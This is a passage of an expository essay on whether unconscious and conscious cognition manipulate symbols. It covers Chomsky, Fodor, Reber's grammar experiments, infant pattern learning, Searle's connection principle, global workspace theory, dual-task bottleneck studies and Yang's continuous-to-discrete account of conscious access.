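Chomsky (1980) explains in *Initial States and Steady States* that the leftmost rule looks easier to learn because it requires only the words and their order. To use the other rule, a learner has to treat "the man who is tall" as a unit, and nothing in the sound shows where that unit ends. Chomsky thinks a scientist from Mars would try the leftmost rule first. He says that children never try it, although they may hardly ever hear a sentence that shows it is wrong. He concludes that people are born with a tendency to form rules about phrases rather than word positions.

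In 1987, Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama tested this on three- to five-year-olds with requests such as "Ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy". The children made many mistakes, but not the one that the leftmost rule predicts. In 2008, Ben Ambridge and colleagues occasionally heard that mistake. They also found that a more common one, saying "is" twice, depended partly on which words usually occur together. More recently, Aditya Yedetore and colleagues, including McCoy, trained artificial networks on speech to children. The networks' questions fitted the leftmost rule better than the correct one, so children seem to bring something to the task that these networks lacked.

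These studies are about how children acquire the rule, but Claim 2 depends on what adults do once they have it. Adults' behaviour has all three marks of symbol manipulation. "Is" is the same item in every sentence. The subject can be any phrase of the right kind, and the same phrase can appear elsewhere in another sentence. Speakers can even turn "The wug that is blick is dax" into "Is the wug that is blick dax?", which they could not do by remembering which words go together, because some of the words are nonsense.

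Block gives a smaller example from pronunciation. In many accents "finger" has a hard g and "singer" does not. The rule is roughly that the g disappears when the word comes from a verb ending in "ng". People who learn that "to bling" means to look under tables call someone who does this a "blinger", without the hard g. They have never heard "blinger" before, so they cannot be using a memorised list, although Block admits that this is weak evidence for a rule inside the head.

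His caution is reasonable. Smolensky's network gave the answers that Ohm's law requires without containing the law, and a network in the brain might do the same with the rules of English. The examples show that speakers' behaviour fits a rule over phrases, but they don't show how the brain produces that behaviour.

### Fodor's language of thought

Fodor gave the most ambitious answer in *The Language of Thought* (1975). On his theory, people think by operating on an inner system of symbols. *On the Bodily Basis of Human Cognition* describes two levels in the theory: mechanical computation on the form of the symbols, and their meaning.

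Suppose someone believes that it is raining or snowing, and then learns that it is not raining. The brain would contain a structure like "R or S" and another like "not R". A mechanism that responds only to the shapes of these structures could produce "S". If the first two are true, the third must be too, so the mechanism reasons correctly without using the meanings of "R" and "S". Fodor used this idea to explain how a physical object could think.

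People don't notice themselves doing any of this, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used that as an objection. Someone who thinks about going to a restaurant cannot say which rules and symbols are involved. Tim Crane's *Consciousness and the mechanical mind* gives the standard reply, that the theory never implied people could observe the computation. The reply is fair, but it means the evidence for the theory has to be indirect.

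Fodor expected the theory to work for modules but not for open-ended reasoning. According to Susan Schneider's *The Central System as a Computational Engine*, one of his reasons was that the effect of a belief depends on a person's other beliefs. Learning that the espresso machine is broken ruins a plan for breakfast but doesn't affect a plan to visit London next year. Fodor doubted that a process sensitive only to the form of each symbol could allow for this. Schneider answers that a simple chess program does something similar while only manipulating symbols. The opponent's first move affects the program's plans differently depending on what else is in them.

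### Symbols in perception and quick judgement

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues mostly leave grammar aside and look for symbols where thought seems least like language. They list six properties of a language of thought. Two are the discrete parts and independent roles described earlier. The other four are that some parts describe others, as "smokes" describes John in "John smokes"; that representations can contain logical operators such as "not" and "or"; that they can be used in inference; and that they can stand for abstract categories, such as bottles of any shape. These properties need not all occur together, but each makes the others more likely.

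Much of their evidence from perception concerns object files, the temporary records that the visual system keeps of objects as they move. In an experiment that Daniel Kahneman, Anne Treisman and Brian Gibbs published in 1992, letters appeared briefly inside shapes and vanished, and then the shapes moved. People named a letter faster if it reappeared in the same shape. Later experiments found a similar benefit when the word "fish" came back as a picture of a fish, so the record contains something more abstract than an image. People can also forget an object's colour and still remember its tilt, as if the record stored them separately.

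This evidence suggests separable parts and abstract content, but it does not show a rule operating on them. A graded system with separate groups of neurons for colour and tilt could also lose one and keep the other.

Evidence of unconscious inference would be more damaging to Claim 2. In 2012, Carlo Reverberi and colleagues showed people a visible premise such as "if there is a 3, there is an 8", followed by a hidden second premise, "there is a 3". People then judged faster whether a visible 8 was odd or even. But the first premise puts 3 and 8 side by side, so the hidden 3 may have activated the 8 by association alone. The researchers found no such effect for the inference from "A or B" and "not A" to B, which association would not help with but Fodor's mechanism should handle just as easily.

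Quick likes and dislikes are another kind of evidence. Thomas Mann and Melissa Ferguson reported in 2015 that people formed a bad impression of a man who broke into his neighbours' houses and took precious things from the bedrooms. When they learned that the houses were on fire and that he was saving children, even their automatic reactions to his face became positive. An association built up gradually should not reverse so easily, which suggests that reasoning changed the reactions. But people read the new information consciously and may have drawn the conclusion consciously too, so the study doesn't show that the reasoning was unconscious.

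Several commentators think the case for symbols fails for a more general reason. Lupyan (2023), in *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, argues that people's actual thinking is a poor fit for separable parts, independent roles and logical operators. In earlier work, he found that some educated adults classify 798 as odd, apparently because two of its digits are odd, even though they can state the rule for even numbers. This is also a problem for Claim 3, since a conscious judgement about whether a number is odd should not depend on how many of its digits are odd.

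Others accept part of the case. Another commentary, *Language-of-thought hypothesis* (2023), treats the theory as a sometimes useful simplification of processes that do not fully meet its requirements, much as Smolensky treats rules. Hartshorne and his co-authors agree that symbols are part of the best explanation but think they make sense only alongside other kinds of representation. The cognitive scientist Steven Phillips adds in *A category theory perspective on the Language of Thought* (2024) that the theory assumes a connection between symbols and other formats without explaining it. That gap matters for vision, where the input to the eye is graded. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum respond in *The language-of-thought hypothesis as a working hypothesis in cognitive science* (2023) that the hypothesis is a source of specific questions for the coming decade. *The Cross‐Linguistic Coordination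 of Overt Attention and Speech Production* (2026) still lists whether the language of thought is symbolic as an open question.

### Learning a made-up grammar

It is hard to know what a speaker of English has heard before. The psychologist Arthur Reber avoided this problem by inventing a grammar. In a 1967 experiment, people memorised strings of letters without knowing that a set of rules had produced them. Reber then told them that there were rules, but not what they were, and asked them to judge whether new strings obeyed them. They were right 79 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing, but could not state the rules. Reber concluded that they had unconsciously abstracted the grammar.

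A simplified grammar shows why others doubted this. Every string starts with MTV, continues with any number of Ts and ends with X, so MTVX, MTVTX and MTVTTX all obey the rules. Someone who has studied these three strings will have seen the pairs MT, TV, VX, VT, TX and TT.

| New string | Does it obey the grammar? | Are all its pairs familiar? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MTVTTTX | Yes | Yes |
| MXTV | No | No (MX and XT are new) |
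| MTTVX | No | Yes |

A person who remembers only pairs will sort the first two strings correctly and accept the third by mistake. Pierre Perruchet and Chantal Pacteau found this kind of pattern in 1990. People rejected strings with new pairs much more easily than strings that put familiar pairs in the wrong order. Those who had studied only a list of pairs did about as well as those who had studied whole strings. People's recognition of the pairs was also good enough to account for their sorting. So they may have used conscious memories of fragments and been unable to state the rules because they had never learned them.

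Even if Perruchet is right, some of the learning is unconscious. Barbara Knowlton, Seth Ramus and Larry Squire reported in 1992 that patients with amnesia sorted new strings as well as other people did, although they were worse at recognising the strings they had studied. The patients must have kept something they could not deliberately recall. But the strength of a link between M and T is graded, so unconscious memory for fragments is consistent with Claim 2.

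Memory for letter pairs cannot explain all the results. In some experiments, Reber and others changed the letters between study and test, so that MTVTTX, for example, became BCDCCF. People still did somewhat better than chance, although every pair was new. Lee Brooks and John Vokey suggested in 1991 that people compare a new string with a particular string they remember. BCDCCF and MTVTTX have the same arrangement of repeated letters, which a person can notice without knowing any grammar. Noticing this arrangement is more abstract than remembering fragments, but much simpler than keeping track of phrases, as speakers of English do.

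### Patterns that infants pick up

In 1999, Gary Marcus and colleagues tested whether seven-month-olds can learn an arrangement of this kind. Infants listened for two minutes to three-syllable sentences. Some heard the pattern ABA, as in "ga ti ga", while others heard ABB, as in "ga ti ti". The experimenters then played sentences made entirely of new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe", and measured how long the infants looked at a flashing light beside the loudspeaker. Infants looked for about 9 seconds on average when the pattern was new and 6.3 seconds when it was familiar.

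Statistics about particular syllables cannot explain this, because the infants had not heard "wo" or "fe" earlier in the experiment. Marcus and colleagues argued that the infants had learned a rule over variables, such as "the third item is the same as the first", which applies to any items. They also compared ABB with AAB to make sure the infants were not just listening for a doubled syllable.

Critics replied that a network could do the same if it could already tell whether two sounds were alike. It would only need to compare each syllable with the one before. ABA then becomes "different, different", ABB becomes "different, same" and AAB becomes "same, different". Mark Seidenberg and Jeffrey Elman built such a network in 1999, and first trained it to judge whether syllables were the same. Marcus objected that this training supplied the network with the rule. The disagreement is partly about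 whether detecting sameness already counts as an operation on variables. It need not, because sounds can be more or less alike.

The effect appears to be real, though it varies. In 2019, Hugh Rabagliati and colleagues analysed 63 experiments with 1,318 infants and found that infants learned such patterns most reliably from sounds or sights that meant something to them. A rule that applied to any item should not depend on whether the item is meaningful, although infants may pay more attention to meaningful things.

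The study is also weak evidence about unconscious processing. Adults who hear "ga ti ti" and "wo fe fe" notice the repetition, and seven-month-olds can't report whether they do too. If infants hear the pattern consciously, then even showing that they learned a rule would not affect Claim 2.

### Following a rule and conforming to one

A person can behave as a rule requires without using the rule. De Sousa (1991), in *Does the Eye Know Calculus?*, contrasts a falling stone with a cook who has memorised a recipe. The stone's motion follows an equation of which the stone has no knowledge, while the cook can state the recipe, give reasons for it and use it at will. Riding a bicycle falls between the two. To stay upright, a cyclist must steer so that the curvature of the path is proportional to the angle of lean divided by the square of the speed. Cyclists do this, but learning the formula does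 not help anyone to ride.

In *The Explanation of Cognition* (1997), Searle says that following a rule requires the content of the rule to be part of the cause of the behaviour. In Britain, a driver could follow "drive on the left" or "keep the steering wheel nearest the centre line". Both predict the same movements, but most drivers follow only the first. The person must also have the concepts used in the rule, be able to break it, and be able, at least in principle, to become conscious of it. Searle's dog Ludwig catches tennis balls that bounce off a wall, and on a computational explanation he follows a rule about angles, speed and elasticity. Searle thinks such explanations clearly meet only two of his eight conditions.

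The philosopher Michael Devitt calls the idea that the mind represents linguistic rules "implausible and unsupported", in a passage that Slezak (2007) quotes. On this view, linguists describe the language, not the minds of its speakers.

Yet even a system built on symbols must conform to some rules that it does not represent. De Sousa uses Lewis Carroll's fable of Achilles and the Tortoise to explain why. The Tortoise accepts P and "if P then Q", but refuses to conclude Q until Achilles writes down the rule that allows this step. When he does, the Tortoise demands another rule for applying that one, and so on for ever. At some point a system has to draw the conclusion just because it is built that way. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues likewise think that the rules of inference in a language of thought are part of its machinery rather than rules it looks up.

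The pocket calculator discussed earlier contains numerals but no statement of the rule for carrying. If the brain handled phrases as the calculator handles numerals, speakers would conform to their grammar without following it, and Claim 2 would still be false.

### Searle's connection principle

Searle tried to rule out unconscious rules altogether. He developed the argument at length in 1989 and published a condensed version in 1990. The version that Searle gives in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) runs as follows:

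1. Water running downhill behaves as if it were looking for the easiest route, but it has no real aims. Real mental states have their meaning in themselves, not because an observer describes them that way.
2. Unconscious beliefs are real mental states. A man in a dreamless sleep really does believe that Denver is the capital of Colorado.
3. Every belief or desire presents its object in a particular way, which Searle calls its aspectual shape. A man can want water without wanting H₂O, even though they are the same stuff.
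4. Facts about behaviour or neurons do not by themselves amount to an aspectual shape. Anyone who looks for water is also looking for H₂O.
5. While a state is unconscious, nothing exists except neurons and their activity.
6. An unconscious state can therefore have an aspectual shape only because it could become a conscious thought with that shape.
7. To call a state unconscious but mental is to say that the brain has a feature capable of causing such a thought, even if damage or repression prevents it.

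Searle calls this conclusion the connection principle. A belief that someone is not thinking about satisfies it, but a rule that nobody could ever become conscious of does not. Searle thinks talk of such a rule describes only neurophysiology.

Searle's best example is the reflex that steadies the eyes. When a person looks at something and turns their head 10 degrees to the right, their eyes turn about 10 degrees to the left, which keeps the image still. Fluid moving in the inner ear sets off nerve signals that travel through the brain stem and cerebellum to the eye muscles. This mechanism explains the movement without the brain unconsciously following a rule such as "move the eyes by an equal and opposite amount". The reflex can look like rule-following because it is complex, serves a goal, handles endless combinations of movement, and adapts if the person wears magnifying glasses. Searle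 compares it with a plant that turns its leaves to the sun because of a hormone, not because it wants to survive.

He then applies the same reasoning to universal grammar, the restrictions on possible languages that Chomsky thinks people are born with. Searle accepts that people have an innate device for learning language and that it can learn only some kinds of language. But people also see blue and not infrared, and nobody says they follow the unconscious rule "if it is infrared, don't see it". The visual system simply works that way, and he thinks the same is true of the language device.

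The eye reflex is a warning against treating a rule's successful predictions as proof that the brain uses the rule, because the reflex contains no parts that could correspond to the rule's words. It is a poor model of forming a question, though, because it turns one continuous quantity into another, whereas forming a question depends on whether a string of words is a phrase. To settle whether the brain has separate, reusable states for phrases, we would need to know the mechanism for forming questions, and nobody yet knows it in nearly as much detail as the mechanism of the reflex.

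### Replies to Searle

Chomsky's answer, which Searle quotes from a 1986 book, is that rules have a causal role if they are part of the best theory of how people use and understand language. Scientists accept many things they cannot observe for this reason. Searle replies that this assumes unconscious rules are possible. He thinks the best theory could equally well describe brain structures that do not resemble the rules at all. He is right that it could, but evidence would then have to decide between the two theories, and the connection principle was supposed to make evidence unnecessary.

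In a later exchange of letters, Searle told the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger that Chomsky's programme had since abandoned its early explanatory apparatus, which centred on rules. The change does little to help Claim 2, because Searle had said that the word "rule" was unimportant and that his objection applied equally to principles and constraints.

Block objects to the words "in principle". Searle had imagined people who can never feel a desire for water, although their brains enter the same state as other people's do when they want it. He said that their desire was still accessible in principle, because the same brain state causes a conscious desire in others and something must be blocking it, as in blindsight. Block imagines people who are conscious of using the rule for "singer" and "finger", and whose brains are in the same state as ours when they use it. By Searle's reasoning, ordinary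 speakers have a blockage too, so their rule is also accessible in principle. The same argument would make any unconscious rule that a psychologist proposes accessible in principle.

Searle could insist that the state in an ordinary speaker has no actual power to cause a conscious thought of the rule, but he would need evidence for this claim about brains. The difference between his imaginary case and Block's would then also depend on facts that nobody knows.

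Block also asks what Searle means by "conscious". If he means access consciousness, whether a state is mental would depend on whether the systems for reasoning and speech can reach it, and Block sees no reason why that should affect the state's meaning. If Searle means phenomenal consciousness, he needs to show that there is nothing it is like for a module to apply a rule. Block mentions a 1973 experiment by James Lackner and Merrill Garrett, in which people attended to an ambiguous sentence in one ear and could report little about the speech in the other. The unattended speech still affected which meaning they chose for the sentence. Block thinks nobody knows whether there was something it was like to understand the unattended speech.

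Searle replied that he recognises no separate access sense of "conscious", and that Block was confusing inattention with unconsciousness. He argued that a driver on "automatic pilot" is still dimly conscious of the road, or the car would crash. The same might be true of unattended speech, but this reply hardly applies to grammar, since speakers are not even dimly aware of a rule about subjects.

Other critics reject the link between meaning and consciousness. A defender of the language of thought can say that wanting water and wanting H₂O involve different inner symbols, which lead to different inferences. In *What Is The Connection Principle?*, Fodor and Lepore complain that Searle's only argument is that he can't think of anything else, besides potential consciousness, that would separate real meaning from the imitation. In *Searle and the "deep unconscious"*, Gillett uses Ruth Millikan's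 theory that a state's meaning depends on its proper function, which is roughly the past effect of such states that explains why they survived. Searle would answer that functions depend on our interests. On his view, we say the heart's function is to pump blood rather than to make a thumping noise because we care about staying alive.

The psychologist Bruce Bridgeman suggests that aspectual shape may appear only when the brain retrieves a belief, just as a document on a computer disk has no margins or lines until the machine displays it. On this account, an unconscious state needs no aspectual shape, which removes the puzzle the connection principle was meant to solve.

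### Claim 2 without a computer

Even if the connection principle is true, it does not quite establish Claim 2. Searle accepts that someone used to driving in Britain still follows the rule "drive on the left" without thinking about it, because they could think about it. He also accepts that the grammar of a particular language contains many rules that speakers can become conscious of. The rule for forming questions seems to be one, since anyone can understand it after a few minutes with Chomsky's example. If speakers were following it all along, they were unconsciously applying a rule to phrases. If they were not, then being able to state a rule does not show that someone was following it, as with the cyclist's formula, so Searle needs some other test.

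Searle arrives at a version of Claim 2, that no process permanently closed to consciousness follows rules or operates on meaningful symbols. Smolensky reached a similar position by proposing a different kind of computation for intuition, whereas Searle denies that the brain is intrinsically a computer at all. His wall that adds 0 and 1 is one example of why. A falling stone is another, since people could describe it as computing the distance it falls, s = ½gt². In his view, computation exists only for someone who interprets a process that way, so it cannot explain what the brain does independently of an interpreter.

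Searle's view of the unconscious brain as a physical mechanism resembles Claim 1, but he does not say that each mechanism has one fixed job. He was surprised to find himself defending connectionism, because some of its models turn meaningful input into meaningful output with no rules in between. He would reject Claim 3. His Chinese room argument is meant to show that manipulating symbols is not enough for thought. It describes a man who follows instructions for matching Chinese characters without understanding the characters.

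The argument from grammar therefore holds up better against Searle's objection than against Smolensky's. If phrases have separate, reusable states in the brain, and the brain operates on them, that is symbol manipulation whether or not anyone would call it following a rule. To deny this, Searle would also have to deny that a pocket calculator manipulates symbols. But if a graded network produces the right questions without such states, Claim 2 could be true. A speaker's perfect grammar would then not be evidence of symbols, just as the ability to keep one's gaze steady while shaking one's head is not.

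## The global workspace: consciousness as a serial symbol processor

People can form grammatical questions while they drive, but nobody can work out 23 × 4 and 17 × 6 at once. Global workspace theory's explanation is that most of the brain's processors work in parallel without awareness, while conscious thought has a single channel. Some of its defenders add that this channel works much like a serial computer, which comes close to Claim 3.

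### Many specialists, one channel

The psychologist Bernard Baars set out global workspace theory in the 1980s. He pictured the brain as a collection of specialised unconscious processors that do jobs such as recognising faces or guiding the hand. The processors work in parallel, and their results compete for a place in a workspace with very little room. The workspace broadcasts the winning result to all the processors, and the person is conscious of whatever it broadcasts.

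Suppose someone smells smoke while reading. Once the smell has won the competition for the workspace, the person can do things that a specialized smell processor could not do by itself, such as remembering that they were making toast, asking whether anyone else smells smoke, or getting up to look.

Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and Lionel Naccache turned Baars's proposal into a theory about neurons. Their workspace consists of neurons with long fibres that link distant areas, especially in the prefrontal, parietal and cingulate cortex. If a signal is strong enough, these neurons excite one another until their activity surges, roughly 300 milliseconds after the stimulus. The theorists call this surge ignition. A weaker signal dies away, though it can still speed up a response, as the hidden numbers did.

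The most useful item does not always win. Drousiotis, Spirakis and Nikoletseas (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Foundations of Competition for Conscious Access*, describe a student who is trying to solve a mathematical problem while worrying about an emotionally charged encounter. In their model, each item's score is its value for the task plus the effort that goes into amplifying it. The chance that an item enters the workspace is

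P(item) = e^(β × its score) / the sum of e^(β × score) over all the items

where β sets how sharply the competition separates the scores. Suppose the mathematical problem has a value of 3 and gets 0.5 units of effort, while the worry has a value of only 2 but gets 2.5 units because it is easy to amplify. The scores are 3.5 and 4.5, so the worry wins 73 per cent of the time if β is 1 and 95 per cent of the time if β is 3. This is a mathematical model, not a finding about brains, but it shows how a mind could lose track of what matters without any fault in its specialists.

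*Insights into conscious cognitive information processing* objects that information in Baars's workspace stays there for a few seconds, with no operations to change it. A theory of conscious reasoning has to explain how information enters the workspace and also what happens to it afterward.

### Three functions of consciousness

In 2001, Dehaene and Naccache proposed that the brain can do three things only with conscious information: hold it for more than a moment, combine mental operations in new ways, and start intended actions. Their proposal fits the quick fading of most effects of hidden stimuli, people's failure to chain two operations on an unseen digit, and Marcel's point about the thirsty patient with blindsight.

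Holding information now looks like the weakest item on the list. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that workspace theorists helped to design. They predicted that the workspace ignites when a picture appears on a screen and again when it disappears. In between, they expected the brain to store the picture in a silent, non-conscious state, even though the person goes on seeing it. If so, consciousness may be necessary for storing information and updating it, but not for keeping it stored.

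None of the three functions requires symbols. Someone choosing paint can keep a shade of green in mind, compare it with several samples and pick up the closest, and the shade is a graded quantity throughout. The theory fits Claim 1 because its specialists resemble dedicated hardware, but a specialist could still manipulate symbols, as a pocket calculator does. To support Claim 3, the theory would need an added account of how the workspace computes.

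### A Turing machine made of neurons

Zylberberg, Dehaene and colleagues (2011) argue in *The human Turing machine* that Turing's machine is still a good model of conscious thought. They accept that the brain as a whole looks nothing like a serial computer, since it has a hundred billion processors that work in parallel and respond in a graded way.

Their proposal combines the workspace with productions, the if-then rules of ACT-R. It runs in cycles:

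1. Working memory and the senses supply evidence for many productions at once.
2. For each production, a group of neurons accumulates this evidence, and the groups inhibit one another.
3. The first group to reach a threshold ignites, and its production takes effect.
4. The production changes working memory, moves attention or starts a movement, and the next cycle begins from the new state.

Each cycle takes about 100 to 250 milliseconds. Zylberberg and his co-authors do not work through a multiplication, but 23 × 4 might go like this:

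| Cycle | In working memory | Winning production | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 23 × 4 | If no column is in focus, attend to the units | 3 and 4 |
| 2 | 3 and 4 | If two digits are in focus, recall their product | 12 |
| 3 | 12 | If the product is ten or more, write the last digit and carry the other | Write 2, carry 1 |
| 4 | Units finished, carry 1 | If the units are finished, attend to the tens | 2 and 4, carry 1 |
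| 5 | 2 and 4, carry 1 | If two digits are in focus, recall their product | 8, carry 1 |
| 6 | 8, carry 1 | If there is a carry, add it | 9 |
| 7 | 9, no columns left | If no columns remain, write the number | 92 |

Seven cycles would take between 0.7 and 1.75 seconds, if the person can recall each product within a single cycle.

The person is aware of the 12, the carried 1 and the 92, but not of how they retrieved 12 from memory given 3 and 4, or of the competition between productions. According to the Collège de France slides, Turing divided the work similarly. He assumed that a limited set of elementary operations works without awareness, and that people do everything else by consciously carrying out a series of them.

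This raises the same problem for Claim 2 as ACT-R did because the production in cycle 3 applies to any product of two digits, and a practised adult uses it without putting it into words. A defender of Claim 2 could answer that a production is just a trained connection between two patterns of activity, but then such connections would also be manipulating symbols in the conscious case.

### Why a graded brain might need discrete steps

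The discrete steps solve a problem that the mathematician John von Neumann raised in 1958. In a long calculation with continuous quantities, small errors add up, and later steps amplify early errors.

Suppose each step of a 25-step count adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard deviation of the total is then 0.1 × √25, or 0.5, so the nearest whole number will be wrong about 32 per cent of the time. If the process instead rounds to the nearest whole number after every step, it goes wrong only when a single step is off by more than 0.5, which is five standard deviations. That would happen in about one count in 70,000.

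So a graded brain has a good reason to use symbols when a task takes many steps. That reason doesn't apply to seeing a colour or feeling a pain, which don't take many steps. The argument therefore supports symbols in deliberate reasoning, but Claim 3 requires them in all conscious processing.

Zylberberg, Paz and colleagues (2013), in *A neuronal device for the control of multi-step computations*, simulated a network that counts in this way. Some groups of neurons stand for numbers, and two others act as variables, Count and End. To set Count to 2, the network activates the groups for Count and 2 together, which briefly strengthens the connections between them. To read the value back, it activates Count while the number groups compete until only one remains active, and the strengthened connections favour 2. The value is stored silently in these connections until a production retrieves it,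 and it fades within a few hundred milliseconds unless the network refreshes it.

Each count takes five productions, which in turn find the next number, make it the new value of Count, clear away the working, refresh End, and check whether Count and End are equal. Counting from 2 to 6 therefore takes 20 productions, plus one to stop. At 100 to 250 milliseconds per production, each count would take 500 to 1,250 milliseconds. Logan's trainees took 400 to 500 milliseconds to count one letter, so even at its fastest the network is a little slow as a model of people.

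The researchers also set all the connections by hand and did not explain how a brain would learn them. Still, the network has the three marks of symbol manipulation. It settles on one number or another, its procedure works for any pair of numbers it represents, and the same number can be the value of either variable. So neurons that accumulate evidence gradually can in principle manipulate symbols. But the same design could work in a part of the brain that never contributes to awareness, so it does not explain why only conscious thought would work this way.

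Recordings from monkeys show that brains run operations in sequence. In an experiment that Zylberberg and colleagues describe, monkeys mentally traced a curve to a coloured marker, then searched for a disc of the same colour. Neurons in V1 first responded to the display after about 41 milliseconds. They responded more strongly to the traced curve from about 192 milliseconds, and to the matching disc from about 435 milliseconds. This is a small program in which the tracing supplies the colour for the search, but its operations are visual and don't obviously involve symbols.

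### Two tasks at once

The best evidence of a single channel comes from experiments in which people do two tasks at once. In *Parsing a Cognitive Task* (Sigman and Dehaene, 2005), people decided whether a number was larger or smaller than 45 and whether a tone was high or low. Sigman and Dehaene divided each task into perception, decision and movement, and proposed that any stage of one task can overlap with any stage of the other, except that the two decisions cannot overlap. For the simplest version of the number task, they estimated that the decision took about 550 milliseconds, and perception and movement together about 180.

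Suppose that perception takes 100 of those 180 milliseconds and movement 80. The decision about the number then occupies the channel from 100 to 650 milliseconds after the number appears. Suppose also that the tone task needs 100 milliseconds for perception, 340 for the decision and 80 for movement.

| Tone starts after the number by | Wait before the tone decision | Time from tone to response |
| --- | --- | --- |
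| 0 ms | 550 ms | 1,070 ms |
| 100 ms | 450 ms | 970 ms |
| 300 ms | 250 ms | 770 ms |
| 550 ms | 0 ms | 520 ms |
| 1,000 ms | 0 ms | 520 ms |

In real experiments, the second response also gets about one millisecond faster for each extra millisecond between the two stimuli, until the gap reaches roughly 500 milliseconds.

Sigman and Dehaene tested the model by making one stage of the number task harder at a time. Writing the number as a word slowed perception and added 74 milliseconds when the number came first. When the number came just after the tone, this delay disappeared, because the decision about the number had to wait for the decision about the tone anyway. Numbers close to 45 slowed the decision by 91 milliseconds and also delayed the response to a tone that followed soon after. Asking for two taps instead of one added 175 milliseconds to the number response but did not delay the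 tone response, since a movement can overlap with another decision.

*Dynamics of the Central Bottleneck* (Sigman and Dehaene, 2006) reports a later experiment in which people could not predict whether the tone or the number would come first. When both appeared together, the two responses came within 150 milliseconds of each other on only 0.8 per cent of trials, although people answered with different hands. Spelling out the number made people a little more likely to answer the tone first, which suggests that the task that finishes perception first enters the channel first.

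The channel is not completely passive, however. In the 2005 experiment, the tone task took 720 milliseconds when it came first and 518 when it came second, even with a gap of about a second. Sigman and Dehaene suggest that people spend some time preparing to do two tasks in order. Zylberberg, Fernández Slezak and colleagues simulated this kind of bottleneck in a network of spiking neurons in *The Brain's Router* (2010).

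People also fail to notice the wait. *Subjective estimates of total processing time in dual-tasking* reports that people's estimates of how long their second response took do not change with the gap between the tasks. Some researchers infer that conscious perception uses the same channel as decisions. If so, people become aware of the tone only when the channel is free, after the wait is over.

This is good evidence for a serial stage but not for a symbolic one. The number decision took longer when the number was close to 45, as we would expect if the brain compares graded quantities and accumulates noisy evidence. If the brain instead applied a rule that treated the tens digits as symbols, it would take no longer for 57 than for 97. Sigman and Dehaene also found that most of the variation in response times came from the serial stage. So the process that seems most closely tied to consciousness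 in these experiments is serial and graded, which counts against Claim 3.

Conscious processing is not perfectly serial either. Zylberberg's group accepts that Turing's picture is only an approximation and that one task can partly proceed in the background of another. They cite a finding that an unseen cue can partially activate the brain network for a different task. As with the hidden numbers, unconscious signals seem to reach flexible machinery.

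### Yang's theory of translation

Yang (2026), in *Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation*, connects consciousness with symbols more directly. Yang, a neuroscientist, divides the brain by format instead of by speed or effort. System C is continuous and parallel, and handles perception and movement. System D is discrete and mostly serial, and handles language, planning and logic. In Yang's definition, a symbol meets three conditions:

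- It is one of a set of separate categories, not a position on a scale.
- Its role does not depend on the size or intensity of the input, or on which sense the input came through.
- It can combine with other symbols according to a syntax, so that the same symbol can fill different positions.

Discrete identity and recombination are part of the usual idea of a symbol, but the condition about size and senses makes the definition stricter. Under it, a neuron that sorts shapes into categories does not carry a symbol if it responds only to sight. A neuron in the medial temporal lobe that responds to photographs of Jennifer Aniston and to her written and spoken name comes closer.

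Yang's evidence for recombination comes partly from people and macaques playing an adapted version of Pac-Man. Researchers broke their play down into a few basic strategies, which followed one another according to grammar-like rules. These rules were more complex in people than in macaques. This raises a problem for Claim 2, because players might switch strategies without being aware of it, and by Yang's definition they would then be using symbols unconsciously.

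Yang describes conscious access as a mapping from a neighbourhood of continuous states to a single symbol:

T: N(x) → s

Here x is a point in the brain's continuous space of possible states, N(x) is the region around it, and s is the symbol. Many slightly different views of a dog map to DOG, and the mapping discards their differences. A reverse mapping goes from DOG back to a continuous state that resembles seeing a dog. Yang thinks this is how mental imagery works, with System C filling in the details that the symbol lacks.

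So Yang places conscious access in the translation, not in System C or System D alone. A person has conscious access to something when the brain represents it in both formats at once. Someone who sees a tomato has the symbol TOMATO and a continuous representation of its particular red. This is weaker than Claim 3 because every accessed state involves a symbol but none consists only of symbols. The theory covers access consciousness but not phenomenal consciousness.

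Yang also argues that System D must be serial. A symbol must mean the same thing whether it comes from the eyes or the ears, so all the senses must feed one central process. But shared symbols do not require serial processing, because a hundred pocket calculators can use the same digits at the same time. The two-task experiments are better evidence for a single channel than this argument.

### Yang's predictions

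The main prediction is that brain activity loses fine detail but keeps categories as information passes from sensory to symbolic areas. Suppose that the activity patterns for two different dogs differ by 4 units in the visual areas, and that a dog and a cat differ by 6. In the symbolic areas, the two dogs might differ by only 1 unit while the dog and the cat still differ by 6. Yang derives five predictions:

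- Activity should vary along fewer dimensions in symbolic areas than in sensory areas, and the reduction should be larger for stimuli that people consciously access.
- Differences within a category should shrink, while differences between categories should remain or grow.
- This shrinking should be strong on trials where people report a stimulus, and weak or absent where they miss an identical one.
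- It should lag behind the continuous representation by a measurable time, which practice can shorten but not remove.
- When people imagine something, their sensory areas should show a rougher version of the activity that seeing it produces, with the categories intact.

Yang proposes ways to test these predictions but reports no test of them. Even if experiments found the predicted loss of detail, it might come from preparing the report rather than from becoming aware, because someone who has to say "dog" or "cat" needs the category to answer. Experimenters could check this by varying what people have to report, for example by asking about the animal's exact position.

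Two other predictions distinguish Yang's theory from workspace theory. Yang expects that if the brain broadcast a representation that was still continuous, the person could not report it. People might also consciously recognise familiar words with little late activity in frontal and parietal areas, because practice has made the translation automatic.

Graded experiences are harder to fit into this account. Yang suggests that a graded sense of confidence is not conscious access unless it collapses into categories. But people can report that they are fairly sure, or that 27 + 45 is about seventy. Yang could say that "fairly sure" is a category, but by that reasoning any reportable feeling would count as a symbol.

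### Theories that do not start from functions

Workspace theory and Yang's theory both explain consciousness by what it does. The review *Consciousness in humans and non-human animals* reports that Block divides theories of consciousness into three families. One ties consciousness to particular biological states of the brain, another to higher-order thoughts, and a third includes both workspace and information integration theories.

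Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, identifies consciousness with a system's power to influence itself as a whole. Its measure, phi, is roughly how much the whole system specifies about its own states beyond what its parts specify separately. In a much simplified example, two units are each either on or off. If each unit copies the other's previous state, the pair is integrated, because the current state of the pair reveals both previous states, while the current state of either unit reveals nothing about its own past. If each unit copies only itself, the pair is not integrated, because considering the units together adds nothing.

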